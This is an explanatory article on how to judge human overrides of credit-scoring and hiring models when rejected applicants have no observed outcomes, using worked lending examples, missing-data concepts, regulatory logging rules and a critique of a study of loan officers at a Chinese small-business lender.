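# How to judge human overrides of lending and hiring models when rejected applicants have no outcomes

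## What goes unobserved when an applicant is turned down

Many lenders and employers use a screening model, a scoring rule or algorithm that recommends accepting or rejecting each applicant. In consumer lending, the model typically produces a credit score, which ranks applicants by how likely they are to fall behind on their payments, and the lender sets a cut-off score below which it does not extend credit. In hiring, the model might rank résumés or test results and recommend whom to interview or employ. A loan officer or hiring manager often makes the final decision after reading the file and perhaps speaking to the applicant. When that decision differs from the model's recommendation, it is called an override.

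The usual argument for allowing overrides is that people have private information, meaning things they see or believe about an applicant that the model's data do not contain. In *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its manual for examiners of credit card lenders, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, describes overrides as a way to consider information that the scoring system does not. The chapter, whose text dates from March 2007, also tells examiners to expect considerable caution with overrides wherever the score already predicts losses well. Banks and employers that allow overrides therefore have reason to ask whether they help.

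Nobody can check a decision to reject an applicant by looking at how the applicant turned out. A declined borrower has no loan to repay or default on, and a rejected candidate never does the job.

### Four combinations of recommendation and decision

To judge an override, we need to know three things about each applicant: what the model recommended, what the human reviewer decided, and what happened afterwards. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) argues that evaluations of automated decision systems should keep prediction, final decision and outcome separate, because systems with accurate predictions sometimes fail to improve outcomes once people start using them. Applicants fall into four groups, depending on what the model recommended and what the reviewer decided.

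| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model would accept** | Agreement; outcome observed | Rejection override; no outcome |
| **Model would reject** | Approval override; outcome observed | Agreement; no outcome |

In an approval override, a person accepts an applicant the model would reject, and in a rejection override, a person rejects an applicant the model would accept. Lenders name these by the side of the cut-off on which the applicant's score falls. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) calls the approval of someone who misses the system's criteria a low-side override, as when an applicant outside the automatic approval range gets the card after manual review. In a high-side override, a reviewer declines an applicant the system would have approved automatically, generally because derogatory information has come to light.

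Only approved applicants have outcomes, so a human override can be checked against an outcome only when the human approved the applicant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a company that wanted to bring machine learning into microlending, the business of making very small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant whom the new system predicted would default, the repayment records showed whether the system was right. When the officer had refused an applicant whom the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check.

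The two kinds of mistake also harm different parties. When an officer approves a borrower who then defaults, the lender loses money and the default appears in its accounts. Turning away someone who would have repaid mainly hurts that applicant, as D'Amour points out, and no report will show it. A lender that reviews only its visible mistakes will therefore review its officers' approvals but not their refusals.

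Some statistics are uninformative when computed only on accepted applicants. Suppose a lender wants to know what share of creditworthy applicants each officer approves. Among accepted applicants, this share is 100% for every officer, good or bad, because the data exclude the creditworthy people they refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves a version of this for fairness audits. It shows that an auditor who uses only accepted people to compare the acceptance rates of qualified people in two demographic groups will find a gap of zero, whatever the true gap is.

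### Two names for the problem

Credit-scoring specialists address this gap with reject inference, a family of methods that estimate how declined applicants would have repaid. The FDIC manual treats it as a normal step in building a score. According to the manual, a development sample normally holds at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and the modeller then makes assumptions about how the rejected applicants would have performed. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) cites work on the subject from as far back as 1993, by Hand and Henley.

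D'Amour credits *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and four co-authors, with coining the other, more recent name, "selective labels". In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined who would have one. The paper's main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant.

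The two literatures address the same missing data, but mostly for different purposes. Work on reject inference has concentrated on training better scores, and Kozodoi and colleagues note that evaluation has had less attention in credit risk. Lakkaraju and co-authors started from evaluation, asking how to tell whether a model does better than the people who currently decide. Judging overrides is also an evaluation problem, so a reject inference method that slightly improves a score will not necessarily provide a trustworthy assessment of the officers.

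### Potential outcomes and observed outcomes

Statisticians describe this problem using potential outcomes. For each applicant, let Y(accept) be the outcome if the lender made the loan, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Every applicant has a Y(accept), including those the lender turns down. The observed outcome equals Y(accept) for accepted applicants and is blank for everyone else. The question about overrides concerns Y(accept) both for applicants the person accepted but the model would have rejected and for applicants the person rejected but the model would have accepted. The records contain it only for the first group.

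The notation relies on an assumption that D'Amour states in a comment on a statistical framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues: an applicant's outcome depends on the decision itself, not on how it was reached or on what happened to other applicants. That is often reasonable, but overrides can violate it. An officer who approves someone against the score may set a lower credit limit to be safe, and the FDIC manual lists the size of the credit line as one factor in how an account performs. A manager who fought to hire a candidate may give that person more help than a routine hire would get. In both cases the override has changed the outcome as well as the decision, so the observed record no longer shows how the same person would have done on ordinary terms.

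### Outcomes that exist but are hidden

Labels can be missing in different senses. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study hospital patients whose diagnosis depends on a laboratory test that a doctor may or may not order. An untested patient still either has the illness or does not, so the outcome exists even though the hospital has not observed it.

A loan that nobody made has no repayment history. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish between labels that exist for every individual but stay hidden and labels that come into being only when an applicant is accepted. Their method is meant to handle either kind. Loan repayment and job performance are both of the second kind. A rejected applicant's repayment record with a different lender or performance at a different firm can serve as a stand-in, but the loan terms or managers there were different.

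A hospital with enough money could go back and test a sample of its untested patients, at least while the illness lasts, but a bank can't recover the repayment record of a loan it declined, because the loan was never made. A lender can observe such outcomes only by accepting applicants it would otherwise reject. Lenders mostly don't do this because, according to the FDIC manual, making those loans just to improve a model would be prohibitively expensive and potentially harmful.

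Analysts also can't safely fill in the missing outcomes with an assumed value. In the hospital data that Chang and Wiens examine, analysts have treated untested patients as healthy, which builds the doctors' testing habits into any model trained on the data. Similarly, if a lender counted every declined applicant as a default, every override that rejected an applicant would be correct by definition.

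### Three kinds of missingness

How much we can infer about missing outcomes from observed ones depends on why the outcomes are missing. The standard classification distinguishes three kinds of missingness, which Kozodoi and colleagues define for credit decisions. Here X is the applicant's recorded data, y is the outcome the applicant would have if accepted, and a is 1 if the lender accepts and 0 if not.

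Outcomes are missing completely at random if P(a | X, y) = P(a), meaning that every applicant has the same chance of acceptance. A lender or employer would produce such data by choosing applicants by lottery. The accepted applicants would then be a fair sample of all applicants and, for a lender, their default rate would be a good estimate of the rate among the rest. Ordinary lending never works this way, but lenders have occasionally approved a random batch of applicants, and Kozodoi and colleagues had data from one that did.

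Outcomes are missing at random, a much weaker condition despite the similar name, if P(a | X, y) = P(a | X). Acceptance may depend heavily on the recorded data, but among applicants with the same recorded data it is unrelated to the outcome. A lender that always decides by one scorecard alone meets this condition. In hiring, something close to it could arise when recruiters are inconsistent. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of résumé screening, argues that noisy human decisions introduce experiment-like variation into the data. If two candidates have the same résumé and one gets through only because a more generous recruiter happened to review it, the successful candidate's performance is a reasonable guide to how the other would have done.

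Outcomes are missing not at random if P(a | X, y) ≠ P(a | X), meaning that acceptance (a) is related to the outcome (y) even among applicants with identical recorded data (X). Kozodoi and colleagues give manual overrides as one cause. For example, a lender might reject applicants who have a County Court Judgment (a court order over an unpaid debt, in England and Wales) even though the scorecard, which doesn't include such judgments as an input, would approve them. Applicants with identical recorded data then differ in whether they have a judgment, which bears on repayment, and only those without one get loans. Similarly, an interviewer might reject a candidate with a strong résumé who gives a poor account of the work listed on it. If the interviewer's doubts are sound, hired candidates with the same résumé will perform better than the rejected one would have.

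An override puts the data in this last category only when the officer acts on unrecorded information that predicts default. If the officer's reason is already in the recorded data, or has nothing to do with repayment (a bad mood, or a dislike of the applicant's accent), the outcomes can still be missing at random.

Assuming that rejected applicants' outcomes are missing at random means assuming that the officers' private information did not help predict those outcomes, which is a large part of what a study of overrides is meant to test. Under that assumption, overrides could help only by correcting a model that makes poor use of the data it already has. Kozodoi and colleagues say that outcomes missing at random are hard to distinguish in practice from outcomes missing not at random, because the analyst cannot see the unrecorded factors.

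Trusting the officers instead has the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing labels from human decisions where experts decide consistently, provided one believes that the consistency comes from expertise. That may be a sensible way to train a model, but using those labels to test whether the experts were right would assume that they were.

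### A lender with 10,000 applications

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 10,000 applications, of which its screening model would approve 6,000. Loan officers review the files, decline 500 of the applicants the model would approve, and approve 500 of the 4,000 it would decline. The officers also approve 6,000 in total, so neither they nor the model has an advantage from being stricter.

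| | Officers approve | Officers decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model would approve** | 5,500, of whom 275 default (5%) | 500, defaults unknown | 6,000 |
| **Model would decline** | 500, of whom 60 default (12%) | 3,500, defaults unknown | 4,000 |
| **Total** | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The lender knows one more thing. Accepted applicants with the same scores as the 500 rejection overrides default at a rate of 6%.

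The left-hand column shows a default rate of 12% for the approval overrides and 5% for everyone else, but this gap doesn't show that the officers made things worse. The 5,500 applicants behind the 5% figure get their loans whether the officers or the model decide, so their 275 defaults happen either way and aren't evidence for or against the overrides. The 5% is also an average over everybody above the cut-off, including people with excellent scores, while the approval overrides all come from below it. If the model ranks applicants at all well, applicants from below the cut-off will usually default more often than that average, even when the officers have picked the best of them.

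What the officers actually did was swap one group of 500 for another. Under the model alone, the 500 rejection overrides would have had loans and the 500 approval overrides would not. Call the number of defaults there would have been among the rejection overrides D. Then:

- defaults with the officers' decisions: 275 + 60 = 335, or 5.6% of 6,000 loans
- defaults with the model alone: 275 + D
- defaults that the overrides avoided: D − 60

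The 12% matters when compared with the default rate that the 500 declined applicants would have had. The overrides reduced defaults if that rate is above 12% and increased them if it is below. This comparison covers only defaults, and a lender may reasonably care about other things, such as profit. An employer that replaces some of its model's preferred candidates with its managers' choices needs the same comparison, with failed hires in place of defaults.

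Of the table's two cells without outcomes, only the 500 rejection overrides affect this comparison. The 3,500 applicants whom both the officers and the model would decline get no loan either way. With no assumptions about the rejection overrides, D could be anything from 0 to 500, so the overrides as a whole might have caused as many as 60 extra defaults or prevented as many as 440.

D'Amour gives a general formula for the width of this range when comparing a model with a single group of human decision-makers: (1 + ℓ) × P(person rejects, model would accept). Here ℓ is the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, relative to the cost of a default. The illustrative lender has 500 rejection overrides in 10,000 applications, or 5%. If ℓ is zero, the width is 5% of all applications, so the two extremes differ by 500 defaults. If the lender considers refusing a good borrower as bad as a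 default, ℓ is 1 and the range doubles. More applications will not narrow the range as long as officers keep overriding the same share of them.

Judging the overrides therefore requires a credible estimate of D, and the 6% figure is the natural starting point. If the 500 declined applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same scores, D is 30, the model alone would have had 305 defaults, and the overrides added 30 defaults. This calculation assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the score. If the officers had instead noticed real trouble in those files and the declined group would have defaulted at 20%, D is 100, the model alone would have had 375 defaults, and the overrides avoided 40. Every recorded number in the table is the same in both cases. For the officers to break even, the applicants they declined would have to have defaulted at 12%,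 twice the 6% expected from their scores.

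## Deciding what "helped" means before measuring it

In the lender example, the officers and the model each approved 6,000 people, so comparing their defaults was reasonable. Real officers often approve more or fewer people than the model would, and lenders care about more than defaults. Before estimating anything, an analyst has to choose which version of the model to compare the officers with, which outcome to count, and what terms to assume the rejected applicants would have had. The analyst also has to decide whether to judge a single override, an officer, or the policy of allowing overrides. These choices can change whether the same overrides look helpful or harmful.

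### Comparing at the same acceptance rate

Suppose a loan officer ranks applicants by risk exactly as the model does, but thinks the lender should make fewer loans. Out of 10,000 applicants, the model would approve the 6,000 with the best scores, and she approves only the best 5,000. She has made 1,000 rejection overrides without disagreeing with the model's ranking. Her loans will also default less often than the model's, because the 1,000 people she rejected were the riskiest ones the model would have approved.

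A second officer approves 7,000 people without following the model's ranking, and 420 of them default. To compare the two officers with the model, suppose that 305 of the model's 6,000 borrowers would default, and that the default rate would be 8% among the 1,000 applicants just above its cut-off and 15% among the 1,000 just below it.

| | Loans | Officer's default rate | Model's rate at its own cut-off | Model's rate at the same number of loans |
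|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious officer** | 5,000 | 4.5% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| **Generous officer** | 7,000 | 6.0% | 5.1% | 6.5% |

The generous officer found 7,000 borrowers with 35 fewer defaults than the model's top 7,000 would have had, while the cautious officer ranked applicants just as the model did. But comparing both officers with the model at the model's own cut-off makes the cautious officer look skilled and the generous one look careless.

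Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoid this confusion by comparing each decision-maker with the model at that person's own acceptance rate. They developed the measure for bail judges, most of whom turned out to do worse than the algorithm. Applied to lending, it works as follows:

1. Find the share of applicants the officer accepts.
2. Move the model's cut-off until the model would accept the same share of the same applicants.
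3. Subtract the model's default rate at that cut-off from the officer's default rate.

Using Y(accept) for the outcome an applicant would have with a loan, the measure is:

Δ = E[Y(accept) | officer accepts] − E[Y(accept) | model accepts at the matched cut-off]

Δ is positive if the officer's discretion made decisions less accurate and negative if it made them more accurate. It is zero for an officer who overrides only because she wants to make more or fewer loans.

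When Δ isn't zero, the officer must be ranking some applicants differently from the model, and Angelova and colleagues give two possible reasons. The officer may put more or less weight on data that the model also has, or may be using private information. Either could help or hurt. Private information includes things with no bearing on the outcome, such as whether the local football team won that week, so an officer can know a lot that the model doesn't and still have a positive Δ.

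The model's own cut-off is still the right benchmark for some decisions, such as whether to let the cautious officer override the model. Without her overrides, the lender would make 1,000 more loans, of which 920 would be repaid and 80 would default. The equal-acceptance comparison leaves out these extra loans by design. Her caution is worthwhile only if a default costs the lender more than 11.5 times what a repaid loan earns (920 ÷ 80). Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that other comparisons may be of interest, including one in which the human chooses a new acceptance rate while using the algorithm.

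### The difference comes down to the swapped applicants

In the running example, the officers as a group and the model both approve 6,000 people, so the cut-off doesn't need to move. The 5,500 borrowers they agree on cancel out, which leaves the 60 defaults among the approval overrides and D, the unknown number there would have been among the 500 rejection overrides:

Δ = (275 + 60) / 6,000 − (275 + D) / 6,000 = (60 − D) / 6,000

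More generally, at equal acceptance:

Δ = (defaults among approval overrides − latent defaults among rejection overrides) / number accepted

Latent defaults are defaults that would have happened if the lender had made those loans. If D is 30, the overrides raised the default rate by 0.5 percentage points, and if D is 100, they lowered it by about 0.67 percentage points.

The formula works only if the analyst counts overrides against the matched cut-off. Once the model's cut-off is set to give 5,000 approvals, none of the cautious officer's 1,000 recorded overrides still count, because the model would reject the same people. The lender therefore needs to have kept every applicant's score, since the model's original decisions alone are not enough to work out whom it would have approved at a different cut-off.

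Matching acceptance rates also lets people agree on whether the overrides helped even if they disagree about ℓ, the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to that of a default. With the number of loans fixed, each extra loan to someone who defaults means one fewer loan to someone who would have repaid, so the total cost of the overrides is (1 + ℓ) × (60 − D). Changing ℓ changes the size of this total but not its sign. This holds only if all loans are alike, which in practice they aren't.

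### Default, profit and other aims

Screening models predict outcomes that an organisation has on file, but the person making the decision may care about something wider. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish what people care about, such as creditworthiness or job performance, from the proxy that a model predicts, such as loan default or a supervisor's review. A related problem, known as omitted payoffs, arises when a person pursues a legitimate aim that the recorded outcome leaves out. A loan officer with such an aim can look bad at predicting default while doing what the bank wants.

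Profit is an obvious example. If a borrower repays a loan of size L at interest rate r, the lender earns L × r. If the borrower defaults, *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) calculates the amount the lender recovers as L × (1 + r) × (1 − LGD), where LGD (loss given default) is the share of the amount owed that the lender never gets back. The lender's loss is L minus the amount recovered.

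Suppose every loan in the running example is for $1,000 and LGD is 50%, the average that Kozodoi and colleagues use for the microlender Monedo. The approval overrides come from below the cut-off and pay 25% interest. The rejection overrides had better scores and would have paid 10%, and D is 30. Ignoring funding and running costs, the two groups compare like this:

| | Approval overrides | Rejection overrides, had they received loans |
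|---|---|---|
| **Defaults** | 60 | 30 |
| **Earned on repaid loans** | 440 × $250 = $110,000 | 470 × $100 = $47,000 |
| **Lost on defaults** | 60 × $375 = $22,500 | 30 × $450 = $13,500 |
| **Profit** | $87,500 | $33,500 |

The overrides caused 30 more defaults and raised profit by $54,000. Assuming a 90% loss given default, as *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* does, cuts the gain to $37,200. The gain depends on the difference in interest rates between the two groups. If both had paid 25%, the same overrides would have cost the lender $18,750. A regulator worried about people taking on debts they can't repay might count the extra defaults against the officers even if the overrides were profitable.

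Employers must similarly choose whether to judge hires by how long they stay or how much they produce. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that used a job test to help hire low-skilled service workers. They mainly measured how long workers stayed, which made sense because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training. Managers who more often hired against the test's ranking had workers who left sooner. But those managers may have been deliberately picking people who would be more productive while they stayed.

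Hoffman and colleagues could check this for about a quarter of hires, using output per hour, such as the number of calls handled or tests graded. Managers whose rate of hiring against the test was one standard deviation higher had workers who produced 0.11 fewer units per hour, compared with an average of 8.4. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out more than a very small gain in output. So it seems unlikely that the managers were trading tenure for productivity. The check has its own selection problem, because output data exist only for workers who finished training and started the job, and these workers tended to stay longer than average.

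Some of the aims people pursue through overrides shouldn't count in their favour. Hoffman and colleagues cite a case study of elite professional services firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important factors in hiring. An interviewer who rows and favours other rowers is pursuing an aim that the performance data don't measure, but the employer presumably wouldn't endorse it. It is easier to decide which aims count in bail decisions, because judges in the system that Angelova and colleagues studied may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A judge who secretly pursues other aims falls short of that legal standard, but may still predict those risks well.

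Lenders and employers have to list their own acceptable aims, preferably before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone defending the overrides can usually find an outcome on which the overrides did well. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with several definitions of misconduct, including one weighted by social cost, and got similar results. A lender could likewise run its analysis on both default and profit.

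The choice of outcome also determines how much data is missing. A bank that wants to know whether overrides widen the gap in approval rates between two groups has all the data it needs, because every applicant receives a decision. If it wants to compare approval rates among creditworthy members of each group, it doesn't know which of the applicants it declined were creditworthy. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) can sometimes show that an existing algorithm could be improved, whatever the missing outcomes are, when accuracy means making the correct decision and fairness means equal acceptance rates. In those cases they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. Their results for other measures assume that outcomes are missing at random.

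### The terms of the loan or job

The profit calculation assumed that the rejected applicants would have paid 10%. Even their default rate depends on assumed loan terms, because someone might repay $500 but default on $5,000. Y(accept) therefore has no definite value until the analyst specifies the loan.

The obvious choice is the terms the lender's normal rules would have offered someone with that score. *Credit Scores* (2024) reports that lenders sort borrowers into five risk bands, from "deep subprime" to "super prime", which are critical in setting credit limits and interest rates. Using its own model of default, the paper also estimates that the score puts 26% to 70% of borrowers in the wrong band, with more errors among people with low scores. So the normal terms may suit low-scoring applicants poorly, and some officers may do more good by changing the terms than by changing who gets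 a loan.

An analyst who wants to credit officers with choosing good borrowers needs to separate these effects. Suppose the officers gave their 500 approval overrides half-size loans, and that 75 of these people, not 60, would have defaulted on full-size ones. Suppose also that D is 70 for full-size loans. The overrides then avoided 10 defaults:

60 − 70 = (75 − 70) + (60 − 75) = 5 − 15 = −10

On equal terms, the officers' picks would have produced five more defaults than the people they displaced. Smaller loans prevented 15 defaults, more than offsetting those five. The lender might do even better by letting the model choose the borrowers and giving some of them smaller loans. But the lender can't observe the 75 any more than it can observe D, unless it has made full-size loans to similar people.

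The same problem arises in hiring whenever candidates would have joined different teams or had different managers. It was less serious for the workers Hoffman and colleagues studied, who did one fairly uniform task on their own and mostly didn't report to the managers who hired them. An employer filling senior jobs can't count on that, so it would need to say which job it means before asking how a rejected candidate would have done.

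### One override, one officer or the whole policy

Outcomes can't show whether an individual override was right or wrong. A borrower with a 12% chance of default will usually repay, and a sensible approval will sometimes end in default. We also can't tell which declined applicant a particular approval override replaced, because the comparison is between two groups of 500.

For a single officer, the natural measure is Δ at that officer's own acceptance rate. This can reveal differences that an average hides, such as the minority of judges in the bail study who beat the algorithm. But the sample for one officer can be very small. With 50 approval overrides and an underlying default rate of 12%, an officer would have six defaults on average, but anywhere from two to ten could easily occur by chance. The unknown outcomes of the applicants the officer declined add further uncertainty.

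Pooling officers' decisions can make them appear to disagree with the model's ranking when they don't. Suppose two officers each receive a random 5,000 of the 10,000 applications and both follow the model's ranking exactly, but one approves the top 2,500 and the other the top 3,500. Together they approve 6,000, with 500 rejection overrides from the strict officer and 500 approval overrides from the lenient one, as in the running example. If applicants just above the model's cut-off would default at 8% and those just below it at 15%, as in the earlier comparison, the overrides add 75 defaults and avoid 40.

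Each officer's Δ is zero, and so is the caseload-weighted average that Angelova and colleagues use to measure the effect on the whole system, while the pooled calculation gives 35 extra defaults. Both results are correct, because the officers rank applicants as well as the model does, but the lender would have had fewer defaults if they had all used the same cut-off. The running example's figure of (60 − D) / 6,000 is pooled, so it would include any extra defaults caused by officers using different cut-offs.

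Judging the policy of allowing overrides is harder still, because the policy affects more than the decisions recorded as overrides. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases that judges decided with and without a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* suggests that people may treat a recommendation as a default they are reluctant to depart from, for instance because they fear the consequences. If so, a lender that made overriding easier would probably get different overrides as well as more of them, and past overrides would be a poor guide to how the new ones would turn out.

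Taking discretion away could also have effects that no comparison of past decisions would capture. Hoffman and colleagues warn that it might demoralise managers and would hurt those who have valuable private information. Their study compares managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, which they note is different from an experiment that gives only some managers discretion. Their results are therefore better evidence for restricting the managers who overrule the test most often than for banning exceptions.

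## What override records can show on their own

A lender with a screening model usually has much of the data it needs to judge overrides: each applicant's score, the officer's decision and the repayment record for any loan. It can learn a good deal about its approval overrides from these records, but it can estimate the combined effect of all its overrides only as a range. The width of that range depends on what the lender assumes about the applicants its officers declined.

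### What supervisors ask banks to record

Article 172(3) of the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation covers banks that use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold. These banks must document when staff may override a rating, record each override and the person responsible, and analyse the performance of exposures (loans and other amounts the bank could lose) whose ratings were overridden. The analysis must assess each responsible person's overrides separately.

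The article concerns risk grades, not lending decisions. Moving a borrower to a different grade counts as an override even if the borrower gets the loan either way. A grade change overrides an approval or rejection only if it moves the applicant across the cut-off.

Staff can also change what goes into the model. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), which reproduces part of the European guidelines, separates overrides of a rating's inputs from overrides of its output. For example, if the model recommends declining an applicant, an officer might raise the recorded income after seeing payslips. The model then recommends approval, and the officer approves. A log that compares only the last recommendation with the decision will count this as agreement, although the officer reversed the model's original recommendation.

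The model's original output can also get lost when a bank sets its predicted default rates using the grades borrowers held after any overrides. The European Banking Authority (EBA) told a bank that it should generally do this, which makes sense for calculating capital. But the predictions then include some of the officers' judgement, so an analyst comparing officers with the model also needs the grades from before the overrides.

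Supervisors also ask banks to monitor how often staff override models. According to the European wording in Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, a bank with many overrides should improve its model, and a bank whose overrides significantly weaken the model's predictions should make sure staff apply overrides correctly. *Input and Output Overrides*, from the rulebook of the United Arab Emirates' central bank (CBUAE), is stricter and requires banks to recalibrate or replace any model that staff override often and by a large amount. Bahrain's central bank, the CBB (2008), requires banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately.

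A high override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because the model may be poor or the staff may be overconfident. The Emirati rule attributes a high rate to the model, but in the hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues, the managers who most often overrode the test hired people who left sooner.

American regulators ask for much less. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance never mentions overrides. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and notes that documentation can help a bank track exceptions. But it sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026),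 which also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

None of these rules covers hiring, but an employer that wants to judge its overrides needs much the same log as a bank:

- the model's original inputs and score, from before anyone changed them
- the final decision, who made it, and the reason that person gave at the time
- the terms or job that the normal rules would have offered, and what the applicant was actually offered
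- whether the applicant accepted
- all of the above for rejected applicants too, as far as it applies

### Only approved loans have a performance record

Article 172(3) requires banks to analyse the performance of exposures. A declined application never becomes an exposure, so a bank could comply fully with the article and still learn nothing about how the loans it declined by override would have performed.

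A useful test of approval overrides is to compare actual defaults with the number the model predicted for the same people. The bank that put the question to the EBA described a version of this test for grades. Suppose an officer moves borrowers to a safer grade, and they default less often than the old grade implied but more often than the new one implies. The officer was right that they were safer than the model predicted, but moved them too far.

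Suppose the model in the running example had predicted a 15% default rate for the 500 approval overrides. Since 12% defaulted, the officers had picked people safer than their scores suggested. This is evidence of skill, but the model's 15% may rest on very few past loans, because the lender rarely approves anyone below the cut-off. The officers may also have given these borrowers smaller loans.

This kind of skill also doesn't show that the overrides reduced defaults. The officers' picks did better than the model predicted, but they replaced 500 applicants, and borrowers similar to those applicants default at 6%.

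Tracking each officer's defaults can also change how officers behave. One who worries about the figures can improve them by declining more people.

### A lender that went against its model on most of its loans

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses unusually detailed records from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model made all the company's lending decisions. After regulators capped interest rates, the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their risk, and the model rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. The company then hired loan officers to make the final decisions. They see the model's recommendation, meet online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and then set the amount, interest rate and term.

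The study covers 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended denying 61% of them. Officers also lent more than the model recommended (CNY 161,846 on average, against CNY 126,947), at a lower interest rate (14.5% against 18.2%) and for a longer term.

For each loan, Chen and colleagues subtracted the profit they estimated under the model's recommendation from the actual profit, then divided by the amount the borrower drew. The average was about −0.5%, which suggests that the officers slightly reduced profits. But the median was almost zero, and the officers did better than the model on 52% of loans. A relatively small number of large losses pulled the average down.

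#### Estimating the model's profit

Nobody knows what these borrowers would have done with the loans the model recommended, so Chen and colleagues built a hypothetical profit from the actual repayments:

1. Divide the model's recommended credit limit by the officer's limit, and multiply the amount the borrower actually drew by this ratio.
2. Multiply the principal the borrower actually repaid by the same ratio.
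3. Calculate interest at the model's recommended rate, keeping any discount the borrower really received.
4. Convert the payments to present values and subtract the amount lent.

In their worked example, the model recommends a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8%, the officer allows ¥200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower draws ¥100,000. Because the borrower drew half of the officer's limit, they assume the borrower would also have drawn half of the model's limit, or ¥50,000. The actual profit is ¥5,933 and the hypothetical profit is ¥3,491, a difference in the officer's favor of 2.44% of the ¥100,000 drawn.

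But the model's limit would also have allowed this borrower to draw the full ¥100,000. If the borrower had done so, the hypothetical profit would have doubled to ¥6,982 and the officer would have been behind by 1.05%. The assumption in step 1 therefore determines whether the officer's judgement looks good or bad in this case. It could matter a lot in the full sample too, because differences in loan size accounted for 89% of the explanatory power of the paper's regression on loan terms and AI denials.

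The calculation also assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would have defaulted on the model's. Miao Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, considers this the most troubling assumption. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower can't keep up with the payments, the officer may have caused the default, but the calculation treats the model's smaller loan as a default too. It therefore makes the worst human decisions look less harmful than they were.

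Liu suggests estimating how the chance of late payment varies with the loan's amount, rate and term, and then predicting that chance for the model's terms. That would help, but if officers give their largest loans to the applicants they trust most, large loans will look safer in the data than they are.

#### Loans the model would have denied

The model recommends an amount, rate and term even when it recommends denial. Chen and colleagues calculate a hypothetical profit on those terms for the 61% of loans that the model would have denied, although the company would not have made these loans if it had followed the model. The comparison therefore tests whether the officer set better terms than the model, not whether the officer was right to approve the loan.

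Chen and colleagues recognise the problem. As a check, they replaced the model's interest rate on these loans with the average rate the company had charged in the previous month, reasoning that the company would have lent the money to somebody else. Their findings about when officers add value still held. But the check doesn't make a comparison with another borrower, because it keeps the amount the model recommended for the same applicant.

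A simpler test would be whether these loans earned more than the company could have made with the money elsewhere. The paper reports that these loans were less profitable than those both the officer and the model approved. Like the gap between the 12% and 5% default rates in the running example, that difference doesn't show whether the loans were worth making.

#### Applications the officers declined

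The data contain no applications that officers declined. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some applicants the model approved and officers declined may have been profitable. Without those applications, we also can't compare officers with the model at the same acceptance rate. The company brought in officers partly because the model was rejecting too many people, so many overrides may reflect a wish to lend more rather than a different view of who was risky.

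Miao Liu recommends at least counting the applications that the model approved and the officers declined. He suggests that, for the paper's tests of when officers add value, a share below 5% would be of little concern, while 20–30% would call for stronger caveats. But even 5% can be a lot when judging the overrides as a whole. In the running example, rejection overrides are 5% of applications, and the verdict depends entirely on them.

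The tests he refers to compare some approved loans with others. The officers' profit relative to the model was 0.86 percentage points higher when their notes mentioned support from the borrower's family. It was 1.05 points lower when officer and borrower came from the same province, and 1.39 points lower when the borrower had unpaid loans elsewhere. These comparisons are more believable than the −0.5% average because errors in the hypothetical profit that affect all loans equally cancel out.

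The records still depend on who got a loan. An officer who hears that a borrower's children will help with the payments may note this and approve the loan. Another officer may learn that the family has refused to help, and decline. Both have used private information, perhaps equally well, but only the first case is in the data. Miao Liu therefore thinks the study probably overstates the benefit of such information.

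### The range with no assumptions

When a lender does keep its declined applications, it can calculate the most its overrides could have raised or lowered the default rate. In the running example, D, the number of applicants rejected by override who would have defaulted, could be anything from 0 to 500. The overrides therefore raised the default rate by at most 1.00 percentage point or lowered it by at most 7.33 points.

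Most of this range favors the officers only because 12%, the default rate of the approval overrides, is closer to 0% than to 100%, so it isn't evidence that the overrides helped. The midpoint isn't a sensible estimate either, because it would require half of the declined applicants to default, when accepted applicants with the same scores default at 6%.

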